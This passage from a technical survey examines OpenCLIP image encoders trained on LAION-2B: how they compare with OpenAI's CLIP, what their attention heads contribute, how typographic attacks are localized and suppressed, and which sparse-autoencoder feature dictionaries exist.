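In a release's name, the part after "laion2B" describes the training run. "s34B" means 34 billion samples seen, and "b88K" means a batch of about 88,000 pairs, according to a Hugging Face reply to AlexWortega, who had asked how the g/14 and bigG/14 releases differ. The reply also notes that g and bigG are different architectures, which is easy to miss because Cherti and colleagues write bigG, the larger one, as a plain capital G.

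A sample seen is one showing of one pair, so repeats count. The L/14 encoder was trained on 32 billion samples, or about 14 showings of each of the 2.32 billion pairs on average. The number varied because training drew files of pairs at random with replacement, according to LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14*. Training ran for 160 rounds of 200 million samples each. The batch size was about 79,000 for the first 68 rounds. Then the loss spiked and training failed, and the team restarted from round 69 with higher numerical precision and batches of 86,000. The "b82K" in the encoder's name is a rough average of the two batch sizes.

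The sample counts are also approximate. Cherti and colleagues list 34 billion samples for L/14 and H/14 and 13 billion for the shorter g/14 run, while the release names use 32 and 12 billion. LAION's announcement of the three models, *Large scale OpenCLIP*, uses both 32 and 34 billion.

The bigG encoder was trained less conventionally than the others. According to LAION's *Reaching 80% zero-shot accuracy with OpenCLIP*, the team used FLIP, which speeds up training by hiding part of each image, and model soups, which average the weights of several trained models.

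### What people use them for

The encoders' model cards differ little. LAION describes L/14 as a research model for zero-shot classification and for image and text retrieval, and also suggests fine-tuning it or using it to guide image generators. It treats any deployed product, commercial or not, as out of scope and advises against using the model with languages other than English. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* and *Model Card for CLIP ViT-g/14* repeat this almost word for word.

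Many people have used these models through image generators. The Decoder's *New CLIP model aims to make Stable Diffusion even better* reports that DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion have CLIP encoders built in. Stable Diffusion 2 took only its text encoder from OpenCLIP's H/14, so a dictionary for the H/14 image encoder does not describe the embeddings the generator uses. For interpretability, the B/16, L/14 and H/14 encoders matter most so far, since Gandelsman and colleagues used these three for the decomposition described earlier.

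OpenAI's encoders use QuickGELU, a fast approximation of the nonlinear function GELU, in their MLPs, while LAION's g/14 and bigG/14 use GELU itself, according to zeromodels' *clip_vit_g_14*, a port of the g/14 model. Loading an encoder with the wrong function changes the activations slightly in every layer, and a dictionary trained on those activations would describe a different network from the one that was released.

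### The same architecture on different data

OpenAI released a ViT-L/14 too, so we can compare two encoders of the same size. Cherti and colleagues measured both at the same image resolution:

| ViT-L/14 trained on | ImageNet | Average of 35 classification tasks | COCO image retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million private pairs | 75.5% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| LAION-2B | 75.2% | 54.6% | 71.1% |

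COCO is a set of photographs with captions written by people. In the retrieval test, the model gets a caption and ranks 5,000 images by their similarity to it. The score, called "recall at 5", is the share of captions whose correct image ranks in the top five.

The 0.3-point difference on ImageNet means very little, since Cherti and colleagues trained a ViT-B/32 twice with the same settings and got 63.28% and 63.67%. The ten-point difference on COCO is more meaningful.

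But the LAION-2B encoder in the table saw more than twice as many samples as OpenAI's, which saw about 13 billion, and the near-tie comes from that extra training. Cherti and colleagues trained another L/14 on LAION-2B for 13 billion samples, and it scored 73.1% on ImageNet and 69.2% on COCO. OpenAI's encoder is 2.4 points ahead of that one on ImageNet and 8 points behind on COCO.

The size of the dataset matters less. An L/14 trained on LAION-400M for 13 billion samples scored 73.1% and 68.4%, nearly the same as its LAION-2B counterpart. It is the closest match to OpenAI's encoder, with the same architecture and about the same number of pairs and samples seen. Schuhmann and colleagues count LAION-400M as part of the larger dataset, but Cherti and colleagues do not, because LAION built the two in separate runs of the same procedure. To check whether LAION-400M can stand in for a sample of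 LAION-2B, they trained a ViT-B/32 on 400 million random pairs from LAION-2B. It reached 63.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.4% for one trained on LAION-400M.

Copies of COCO test images in LAION-400M probably don't explain why the encoder trained on it leads OpenAI's by seven points. Cherti and colleagues looked for near-copies with a perceptual hash, a short code that changes little when someone resizes or recolours an image, and found 1.1% of COCO's images in LAION-400M. Even if the encoder would have failed on every one of those images without the copies, they would add only about one point to its score. The hash probably misses some copies, but it would have to miss a great many to account for the gap.

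### How the two families scale

To see whether these differences grow or shrink with scale, Cherti and colleagues trained 29 models. They varied the size of the encoder, the dataset (80 million, 400 million or 2.32 billion pairs) and the number of samples seen. They then fitted a power law to the best models at each level of compute:

$$E = \beta\, C^{\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the error rate and $C$ is the total training compute, that is, the operations needed for one sample times the samples seen. The exponent $\alpha$ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the faster the error falls. Ten times the compute multiplies the error by $10^{\alpha}$, which gives the percentages in brackets:

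| Task | OpenCLIP on LAION data | OpenAI's CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.11 (error falls 22%) | −0.16 (31%) |
| Robustness variants of ImageNet | −0.13 (26%) | −0.24 (42%) |
| COCO retrieval | −0.08 (17%) | −0.05 (11%) |
| Flickr30K retrieval | −0.19 (35%) | −0.10 (21%) |

So OpenAI's models gain more from scale in classification, and those trained on LAION gain more in retrieval.

I would not rely much on the exact exponents. The OpenAI line is fitted to only three vision transformers, because OpenAI's data is private and nobody else can train more of them. Those three differ only in the encoder, while the LAION models also vary in data and training length, so the two lines are not quite comparable. A fairer comparison changes only the encoder, from B/32 to L/14, which takes about 12 times the compute per sample. OpenAI's error then falls from 36.7% to 24.5%, an exponent of −0.16.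 For LAION-400M at 13 billion samples, it falls from 36.8% to 26.9%, an exponent of −0.13. The difference between the exponents is smaller in this comparison but doesn't disappear. Cherti and colleagues found the same pattern when they added OpenAI's convolutional encoders.

The LAION fit has predicted ImageNet accuracy fairly well. It predicted 79.1% for a g/14 trained on 34 billion samples, and the g/14 that LAION later released reached 78.5%. It predicted 80.5% for the largest encoder at 34 billion samples, and bigG/14 reached 80.1% with a somewhat longer run and a changed recipe.

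### Data or batch size?

Cherti and colleagues think the training data explains the different exponents. The main rival explanation is batch size. OpenAI used 32,768 pairs per batch, while most of the OpenCLIP runs used between 79,000 and 90,000. This explanation is reasonable because a larger batch gives each image more wrong captions to reject, which is similar to the task in a retrieval test.

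Their control experiment compared smaller and larger batches on LAION-400M. The larger batch raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.5 points for both B/32 and B/16 and by 0.2 for L/14, about as much as two identical runs can differ. They report this control only for ImageNet, but the large gap is in retrieval.

One of their ViT-B/32 encoders was trained on LAION-2B with the same batch size (32,768) and training length (13 billion samples) as OpenAI's CLIP. It scored 61.7% on COCO retrieval, while OpenAI's L/14, which takes about 12 times the compute per sample, scored 61.1%. Batch size and training length can't explain this result. A few smaller differences in the training recipe remain, but the data is by far the most likely cause.

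It is less clear which property of the data causes the difference. Cherti and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's way of collecting pairs brought them closer to ImageNet. This is plausible because Radford and colleagues searched for pairs using a list of 500,000 queries, to which they added every missing entry from WordNet, the dictionary that ImageNet takes its classes from. LAION instead kept pairs whose image and caption OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored as similar, and retrieval ranks pairs by the same kind of score. Cherti and colleagues propose testing this by varying the filter, for example by using L/14 instead of B/32, but they did not run that experiment.

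### What equal accuracy leaves open

Two encoders that score 75.2% and 75.5% on the same test haven't necessarily learned much the same things, and a feature found in one may not exist in the other. They could both be right on as many as 75.2% of the images or as few as 50.7%. The true overlap is surely nearer the top of that range, but it can't be determined from accuracy alone. Two encoders can also label the same photo correctly for different reasons, as when one recognises a husky by its face and the other by the snow.

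The separate tasks already show large differences behind the near-tie on ImageNet. These are zero-shot accuracies for ViT-L/14 from Cherti and colleagues:

| Task | OpenAI | LAION-400M, 13 billion samples | LAION-2B, 34 billion samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car models | 77.8% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Textures | 55.3% | 60.2% | 62.8% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 54.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 58.5% | 49.5% | 40.8% |

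The advantage on cars seems to be a real effect of the data, because it appears for both LAION datasets and at every encoder size for which OpenAI has a counterpart. A dataset full of product listings and advertisements would plausibly contain many cars captioned with make, model and year. The results on MNIST digits are too erratic to support much of a conclusion about LAION-2B as a whole. The LAION-400M encoder matches OpenAI's, and a LAION-2B ViT-B/32 beats the much larger LAION-2B L/14 by nine points.

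Even the gap on cars may not come from the image encoder. An encoder can represent a class well and still fail at zero-shot classification because the text vector for that class points in the wrong direction. Cherti and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoders on these tasks while keeping the text vectors fixed. The gap on cars shrank from 15 points to less than 4, and on MNIST both L/14 encoders reached 99.6% or more. A low zero-shot score therefore doesn't show that an encoder lacks a feature, though these results don't prove that the information was there before fine-tuning, which can teach an encoder something new.

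A linear probe is a better check because it trains only a simple classifier on the encoder's output and leaves the encoder unchanged. On ImageNet, the probes reached 84.4% accuracy for OpenAI's L/14 and 83.5% for the LAION-2B L/14. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, they reached 87.1% and 90.1%, respectively. Both encoders seem to make most of these classes easy to separate. But a probe can combine any directions in the encoder's output, so it would succeed equally well if one encoder had a single direction for "bicycle" and the other spread the same information over directions for wheels, frames and riders.

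Testing whether the training data changes the features would require comparing the features themselves. The LAION-400M L/14 trained on 13 billion samples would be the best match for OpenAI's encoder, since the more popular LAION-2B release was trained on over twice as many. The test would also need two encoders trained on the same data from different random starting points, because some features may differ between any two runs.

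### Six models and their attention heads

Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, did look inside. They compared the attention heads in the last four layers of six encoders, three from OpenAI and three from OpenCLIP. For each head, an algorithm called TextSpan picked the short descriptions that best matched the head's output. Madasu and colleagues wrote labels for five heads by hand, such as "colors" or "locations", and had ChatGPT label the rest from those examples. They then computed two scores:

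- The **entanglement score** measures how often heads share a label. At zero, every head has a label of its own.
- The **association score** is the share of heads for which at least three descriptions fit the label, as judged by hand.

| Encoder | Training data | Entanglement (lower is better) | Association (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| B/32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
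| B/16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| B/16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
| L/14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to interpret, and that OpenCLIP's smaller models are harder to interpret than OpenAI's while its larger one is easier. Only the B/16 and L/14 rows are relevant to LAION-2B, since the OpenCLIP B/32 was trained on DataComp.

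Each score in the table corresponds to a whole number of heads in the encoder's last four layers, which hold 48 heads in a B-size encoder and 64 in an L/14. On association, the LAION-2B encoders go from 8 of 48 heads in B/16 to 36 of 64 in L/14, which is a good reason not to assume that findings about L/14 hold for B/16. OpenAI's encoders change much less, from 17 of 48 to 29 of 64. The two L/14 encoders differ by seven heads on association and apparently by one on entanglement, and a few changed labels could reverse either difference.

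The entanglement score also depends on how broadly ChatGPT words the labels. Two heads labelled "colors" count as overlapping even if one responds to black-and-white photos and the other to bright red. Fitting three descriptions is an easy standard to meet, and the study reports no check of its hand-made judgements by a second group of people. The text describes OpenAI's larger model as more entangled than its smaller ones, but its score is the lowest of the three. The main limitation is that neither score compares labels between encoders. Two models could have identical scores and no labels in common, so the study can't show whether OpenAI's encoder and the LAION-2B one represent the same properties.

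### Multimodal neurons

The best-known finding about individual concepts in CLIP is that some neurons in a CLIP image encoder respond to one subject in very different forms. Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI reported this in 2021 in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of the written word "spider", and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, both drawn and in costume. Others responded to particular people, emotions and regions of the world.

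An encoder that represents a thing and its written name in the same way, as these neurons do, can mistake one for the other. When Goh and colleagues stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod.

Goh and colleagues studied one of OpenAI's convolutional encoders, so their result doesn't directly apply even to OpenAI's own vision transformers. It would be reasonable to expect the same result in encoders trained on LAION-2B, which also learned from web pictures and their captions, but the studies cited here didn't test single neurons. Cherti and colleagues measured performance on whole tasks, and Madasu and colleagues labelled attention heads. The digit scores above don't answer the question either, because reading a house number doesn't require linking it to anything else.

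One could test this without much difficulty by showing the LAION-2B L/14 photographs, drawings and written names of the same subjects, and checking whether any MLP neuron responds to all three forms of one subject and to little else. If none did, the three forms could still be linked by a direction spread over many neurons. Feature dictionaries are meant to find such directions.

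## What do the attention heads of these encoders contribute?

Gandelsman and colleagues looked for concepts in attention heads instead of neurons, using the B/16, L/14 and H/14 encoders trained on LAION-2B. They found that heads in the last four layers make most of the direct contributions to the final embedding, and that some of these heads specialise in one image property, such as colour or location. Later studies support parts of this account and correct others.

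### From layers to heads and patches

In the layer-by-layer sum for the final embedding given earlier, the attention terms split further. In layer $l$, head $h$ gives each token $i$ a weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each token's vector by a learned matrix $W^{l,h}$ and adds up the weighted results. The layer then adds the outputs of its heads. Leaving normalisation aside, the class token therefore receives

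$$[\text{MSA}^l]_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{h}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

The matrix $P$ that produces the final embedding is linear, so applying it to the whole sum gives the same result as applying it to every piece:

$$M(I) = P[z^0]_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \sum_l P[\text{MLP}^l]_{\text{cls}}, \qquad c_{i,l,h} = \alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}$$

L/14 has 24 layers of 16 heads and processes 257 tokens, which gives 98,688 vectors $c_{i,l,h}$, one for each token $i$, layer $l$ and head $h$. Summing over tokens gives one vector per head, and summing over layers and heads gives one vector per token. All of these vectors lie in the space shared with text. The dot product of a head's vector with the vector for "a photo of a dog" is that head's contribution to the match between the image and those words.

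The last normalisation before $P$ complicates this slightly because it subtracts a mean from the class token and divides by a standard deviation, both of which depend on the whole sum. Gandelsman and colleagues ran the encoder on each image, recorded the mean and standard deviation, and then treated the normalisation as a fixed scaling and shift. They folded the scaling into $P$ and divided the shift equally among the attention terms. The pieces then add up exactly, but removing one leaves the others at the scale they had in the intact encoder.

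### Where the direct effects are

To measure what a component contributes, Gandelsman and colleagues used mean-ablation, replacing its term in the sum with the average of that term over ImageNet's validation images. This removes only what varies from image to image. Doing it to all MLPs at once cost little zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Encoder | Intact | All MLP terms averaged | MLP terms and the class token's attention to itself averaged |
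|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 67.32% |
| L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 73.87% |
| H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 76.29% |

Averaging the attention layers one after another, starting from the first, barely changed accuracy until the last four, where it collapsed. In L/14, these four layers hold 64 of the 384 heads.

These ablations edit only the final sum, so they leave indirect effects unchanged. The 1.1-point loss in L/14 is therefore not an estimate of the effect of deleting the MLPs from the network.

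### Describing a head in words

TEXTSPAN, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues devised to label heads, looks for a short list of sentences that accounts for most of the variation in a head's output:

1. Run many images through the encoder and collect the head's output vector for each one.
2. Encode a pool of sentences with the text encoder, and project their vectors onto the space that the head's outputs span.
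3. Take the dot product of every sentence vector with every output, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Subtract from every output its projection onto the chosen vector $r$, which turns $c$ into $c - \frac{c\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$. Do the same to the remaining sentence vectors.
5. Go back to step 3 until the list is long enough.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers, and four images give $(2,1)$ for a red ball, $(2,-1)$ for a red box, $(-2,1)$ for a blue ball and $(-2,-1)$ for a blue box. The pool holds three sentences:

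| Sentence | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red object" | (1, 0) | 4 | chosen | – |
| "a red ball" | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.08 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| "a round object" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first round picks "a red object", which explains 4 of the total variance of 5. Subtracting its projection leaves outputs of $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the second round picks "a round object". "A red ball" initially explained more variance than "a round object", but most of that variance was due to redness, which the first choice had already explained. Adding the same vector to every output does not change the variance, so any offset between image and text vectors that is the same for all images (part of the modality gap) does not affect the choice.

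The labels depend on the pool of candidate descriptions. If the pool hadn't included "a round object", the algorithm would have picked "a red ball" second, even though the remaining direction represented only roundness. From the second description onwards, each label is the full original sentence, but its direction is only the part left after the earlier directions are removed.

Gandelsman and colleagues built their pool of 3,498 sentences by asking ChatGPT for general image descriptions and then for more sentences of the kinds they had noticed, such as those about colours and letters. A colour head is therefore easy to recognise, but a head for something missing from the pool is matched to whichever sentences are closest.

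A test of the descriptions replaced the output of each of the 64 late heads in L/14 with its projection onto the sentences chosen for that head, and replaced every other term in the sum that forms the encoder's output with its average. With 60 sentences per head, the encoder still reached 72.77% accuracy on ImageNet.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems because a head in L/14 works internally with only 1,024 / 16 = 64 numbers. Its output in the final space has 768 numbers but varies in only about 64 dimensions, so 60 independent directions inside that space will keep most of the variation, whatever words go with them. The comparison between pools is more informative. The ChatGPT sentences did better than the same number of common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences about the ImageNet classes did better still with short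 lists, but reached about the same accuracy with 60.

### What the heads seem to do

These are some of the first descriptions TEXTSPAN chose in L/14, where the layers run from 0 to 23:

| Head | First descriptions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 11 | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph", "Minimalist white backdrop" | Colour |
| Layer 23, head 10 | "Image with six subjects", "Image with four people", "An image of the number 3" | Counting |
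| Layer 22, head 1 | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" | Shape |
| Layer 21, head 11 | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Alberta, Canada" | Location |
| Layer 21, head 7 | "A pin", "A thimble", "A bookmark", "Picture taken in Rwanda" | Unclear |

Properties and heads don't match one to one. Besides the colour head in the table, three other heads in L/14 have only colours and tones among their first five descriptions. One of them, head 9 in layer 21, covers blue, purple, pink and orange, while the colour head in the table leans towards greys and sepia. The counting head's list mixes numbers of people with written numbers, so the head may respond to both, or the text encoder may place "four people" and "the number 4" close together.

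Gandelsman and colleagues also used single heads to search for the images that best matched each description, and the results mostly fitted the description. They also used single heads to find images similar to a given picture. The colour head retrieved images with similar colours, and the counting head retrieved images with the same number of objects.

Many heads resemble the one in the last row. Gandelsman and colleagues offer three possible explanations: such heads may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right words, or several heads may have a role only in combination.

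Estimates of how many heads have a clear role vary widely. *Pruning the Paradox* (Madasu, Lal and Howard, 2025) took five TEXTSPAN descriptions for each late head, had ChatGPT name their common theme, and counted the descriptions that three language models all agreed fitted it. In the LAION-2B L/14, all five fitted for 21 of 64 heads, and at least three fitted for 54. In the LAION-2B B/16, at least three fitted for 37 of 48 heads. In the earlier six-model comparison, where people judged the fit, Madasu and colleagues had found only 8 of 48 for an encoder of the same size and training data.

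The later study compared its language models' judgments with those of one of its authors on 100 descriptions and found close agreement, so poor judging is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Broader labels might explain it. Of the 13 heads in B/16 with a perfect score, four are labeled "Descriptions" or "Descriptive", which would fit almost anything.

Madasu and colleagues also disabled heads by setting their attention weights to zero. Here are some of their results for the LAION-2B encoders:

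| Encoder | Test | Intact | Heads with perfect scores disabled | Heads with scores of 0 or 1 disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L/14 | Food-101 (dishes) | 91.0% | 86.5% | 90.4% |
| L/14 | Country-211 (where a photo was taken) | 26.4% | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| B/16 | Country-211 | 20.5% | 7.5% | 16.9% |
| B/16 | ImageNet-A (difficult photos) | 38.0% | 25.3% | 27.4% |
| B/16 | CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 classes) | 82.8% | 78.9% | 75.4% |

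They conclude that the heads with consistent descriptions matter most. The L/14 comparison is uneven because it sets 21 heads against 3. A fairer control disabled the same number of randomly chosen other heads, and accuracy fell less. In B/16, however, disabling six heads with no consistent description reduced accuracy on ImageNet-A nearly as much as disabling thirteen with a perfect score, and reduced it more on CIFAR-10. In that encoder at least, heads without a consistent description may still contribute substantially to accuracy.

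### Removing the background from bird photos

If the labels are right, removing the heads labeled with a property should make an encoder rely less on that property. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the encoder makes more mistakes when a waterbird appears on land or a landbird on water. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

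They read the TEXTSPAN descriptions, marked every head that seemed to deal with places, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of those heads. For comparison, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

| Encoder | Intact | Best of five random ablations | Location heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| L/14 | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
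| H/14 | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

In L/14, ablating the location heads raised accuracy by 25 points, while ablating random heads raised it by 10 in the best of five trials. An ablation can help for reasons unrelated to a head's label. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that some heads in CLIP's image encoder hurt performance on particular tasks, and improves results by ablating them. Still, the best random trial is a demanding baseline, and the location heads beat it in all three encoders.

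The small gain in H/14 looks like a failure of the method, but the separate groups tell a different story. H/14 recognised only 69.8% of waterbirds even on water, compared with 93.1% for L/14, so it had a problem with waterbirds that no change to the background could fix. A better measure of the background's influence is the difference in accuracy between the matching and the mismatched background for the same kind of bird:

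| Encoder | Waterbirds, before → after | Landbirds, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 22.6 → −1.1 points | 50.5 → 36.8 points |
| L/14 | 26.9 → 14.3 points | 47.1 → 22.0 points |
| H/14 | 32.6 → 19.0 points | 25.4 → 10.1 points |

By this measure, the ablation worked about as well in H/14 as in B/16, although it also lowered H/14's accuracy on waterbirds in front of water to 62.3%. Much of the background's influence remained in all three encoders.

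In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on OpenCLIP encoders of the same three sizes. Ablating the heads chosen with TEXTSPAN raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 62.3% in B/16, from 44.5% to 61.8% in L/14 and from 50.3% to 58.7% in H/14. As in the original study, L/14 gained the most and H/14 the least, but L/14 gained 17 points instead of 25. The intact H/14 also scored 13 points higher than in the original study, so the weights, prompts or data must differ and this is not an exact replication.

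Yeo and colleagues also tested a harder dataset, CounterAnimal, which has 45 classes of animals and includes a set of images whose backgrounds make the animals difficult to recognise. Ablating the TEXTSPAN heads lowered accuracy on this dataset in every encoder, for instance from 66.1% to 62.5% in L/14. A head that lowers an encoder's accuracy at distinguishing two kinds of bird may provide useful information for distinguishing 45 classes of animals.

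Yeo and colleagues conclude that some heads represent the background itself, while others associate a background with a kind of bird. The TEXTSPAN descriptions don't distinguish between the two, so someone who ablates every "location" head also removes knowledge that the encoder could have used properly. To find these heads, they took pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds, compared those the encoder got wrong with those it got right, and looked for heads that contributed more to the mistakes. They then repeated the search with the background as the thing to classify, and found different heads. Ablating the second group damaged background recognition much more than ablating the first.

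They found no such division for gender. On generated pictures of people at work, ablating the heads that TEXTSPAN associates with gender narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women in the ten most biased occupations from 54.7 to 42.7 points in L/14 and from 74.0 to 42.2 points in B/16.

### Where in the image?

Summing the vectors $c_{i,l,h}$ over layers and heads gives one vector per patch. The dot product of this vector with the vector for "An image of a dog" is how much that patch contributes to the match with those words. Computing this for every patch gives a rough map of where the dog is, even though the encoder was not trained to locate anything.

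Gandelsman and colleagues turned these maps into outlines by applying a threshold, after subtracting the average map over all ImageNet classes. They compared them with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 ImageNet pictures:

| Method | Pixels labelled correctly | Overlap with the true region | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 65.7% | 43.8% | 76.1% |
| GradCAM | 70.3% | 44.5% | 70.3% |
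| Chefer and colleagues' method | 69.2% | 47.5% | 78.3% |
| Patch contributions | 75.2% | 54.5% | 81.6% |

Overlap is the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the area of their union. The improvement over raw attention weights makes sense, because a weight measures only how much a head reads from a patch, while the contribution also depends on the information it reads.

By the last layers, a patch token has received information from the rest of the picture through attention. The maps therefore show which tokens the late heads used, which may not be the patches where the information started. The good results suggest that much of the information about an object stays near it, at least for pictures with one main subject.

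One can also make such a map for a single head and a single description. For a photo of the Eiffel Tower, the output of head 13 in layer 22, a location head, best matched the description "Photo taken in Paris, France". The contributions to that match came from the patches showing the tower.

### Heads that transmit written words

In a typographic attack, text in an image misleads the encoder, as when an apple labelled "iPod" fooled one of OpenAI's encoders. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads responsible for this weakness. They studied OpenCLIP encoders from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, some of which may not have been trained on LAION-2B.

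Researchers in one study wrote a wrong class name on each picture from 100 ImageNet classes and trained linear probes on the class token after every layer. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, but information about the written word was nearly absent in the first half of the encoder and rose steeply in the second. A probe on the last layer could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

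The heads that attend to text were identified by pasting text at the bottom of 10,000 photos that contained little text of their own, then measuring what share of the class token's attention to patches went to the patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the layers, stood out with high scores. Heads were then removed one at a time, starting with the highest score. Each removal was kept if it reduced the damage from typographic attacks, and the process stopped before accuracy on clean images fell by a full percentage point.

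The final sets contained at most 10.1% of an encoder's heads. Removing these heads raised accuracy on the pictures with misleading words by 17 to 22 points and changed accuracy on the clean pictures by less than 0.7 points. On RTA-100, a collection of real-world attacks not used to choose the heads, accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points.

This experiment captures effects that the earlier ablations miss. Hufe and colleagues set a head's output to zero inside the network, so every later layer works with the changed class token, whereas Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the final sum. The difference matters because the highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6 of 12, outside the last four layers, which TEXTSPAN analyzes. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, that head also attended more to patches when there was a watermark or copyright notice. However, the procedure does not change the patch tokens,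 so the written word is still available to any system or feature dictionary that uses them.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) objects that attention weights become a noisier guide as encoders get deeper. The results above only partly fit this, since the gain on the ImageNet pictures grew slightly from ViT-B to ViT-G and then fell from 22 points to 17 in ViT-bigG, the largest encoder.

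### How a head differs from a dictionary feature

A head in L/14 contributes something to every image, and its output can vary in about 64 dimensions. "Colour" is a reasonable name for such a space, but it doesn't indicate whether a given picture is red or grey. A dictionary feature has a single direction and a strength that is zero for most inputs, so it might correspond to "red". The architecture fixes which weights belong to a head, but training determines a feature's direction, and several heads can write along that direction. For example, L/14 has four colour heads, but a dictionary might have one feature for red.

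TEXTSPAN and a sparse autoencoder can also divide the same space differently. TEXTSPAN's directions are at right angles, so a head can have no more of them than it has dimensions. In the balls-and-boxes example, once it has chosen "a red object" and "a round object", "a red ball" explains nothing more. A sparse autoencoder can include all three directions, as in the earlier red-ball example.

Two other methods find directions within each part of the encoder instead of giving the part a single label. *From Weights to Concepts* splits CLIP's weights into singular vectors, the main directions of a matrix's output, and matches each with 5 to 50 concepts. Replacing the original vectors with versions rebuilt from these concepts barely reduced zero-shot accuracy on several benchmarks. *Label-Free Localization* applies a sparse decomposition to each head separately, then tests which heads cause the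 encoder to respond to text.

Single neurons may be more like dictionary features than heads are. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measured how MLP neurons affect the final embedding through later attention layers. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and that effect lay approximately along one direction. The experiments mainly used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, so these findings remain to be tested on a LAION-2B encoder.

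The additive decomposition also gives a way to connect heads with features. If $e_j$ is the row of a sparse autoencoder's encoder matrix that detects feature $j$ in the final embedding, then

$$e_j\cdot M(I) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} e_j\cdot c^{\,l,h} + \text{the MLP and starting terms}$$

where $c^{\,l,h}$ is the vector for head $h$ in layer $l$, added up over tokens. Before the bias and the ReLU or TopK step, a feature's score is therefore a sum of contributions from individual heads. If a feature supposedly stands for red, one can calculate how much of its score comes from the four colour heads and how much from heads with no apparent connection to colour.

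## Which feature dictionaries exist for these encoders, and what do they contain?

At least four sets of feature dictionaries exist for encoders trained on LAION-2B. In *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (2024), Daujotas trained a dictionary on the final embeddings of ImageNet photographs and used it to edit pictures. Six weeks later, in *Case Study* (2024), he trained another on images from LAION-2B. In *CLIP-Scope* (2024), Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal released eight dictionaries for the residual stream of L/14. Most recently, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* trained dictionaries on the attention layers of five encoders to find the heads that respond to text.

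| Dictionary | Encoder | Place read | Training images | Features | L0 | Explained variance | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daujotas, June 2024 | bigG/14 | Final embedding | 1.4 million from ImageNet | 163,840 | Not stated | 88% | About 65% |
| Daujotas, August 2024 | Named as g/14, almost certainly bigG/14 | Final embedding | 5 million from LAION-2B | 81,920 | About 60 per image | 65% | About 26% |
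| Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal | L/14 | Residual stream, eight layers | 4.5 million, apparently from translated LAION-2B-multi | 65,536 per layer | 32 per token | 64% to 76% | Under 0.1% |
| *Label-Free Localization* | B/16, L/14, H/14, g/14, bigG/14 | Attention output, last fifth of the layers | ImageNet training set | 12,288 (B/16) to 26,624 (bigG/14) per layer | 128 | 88% to 91% (B/16), 74% to 86% (H/14) | Not stated |

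This section omits some widely cited dictionaries because they were built from the activations of other encoders. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) and *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) both used OpenAI's CLIP encoders. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) lists a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-2B among its models, but its detailed feature results come from a ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp.

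### The ImageNet dictionary

Daujotas trained a sparse autoencoder on bigG/14 embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images. Each embedding has 1,280 numbers, and the autoencoder has 128 times as many features, or 163,840. About 58,000 of these features activated for at least one of the images, and the other 105,000 or so are dead.

The dictionary has many dead features, but it was trained on fewer than nine images per feature, with only one vector per image. Daujotas suspects that he undertrained the dictionary, and he used no method for reviving dead features.

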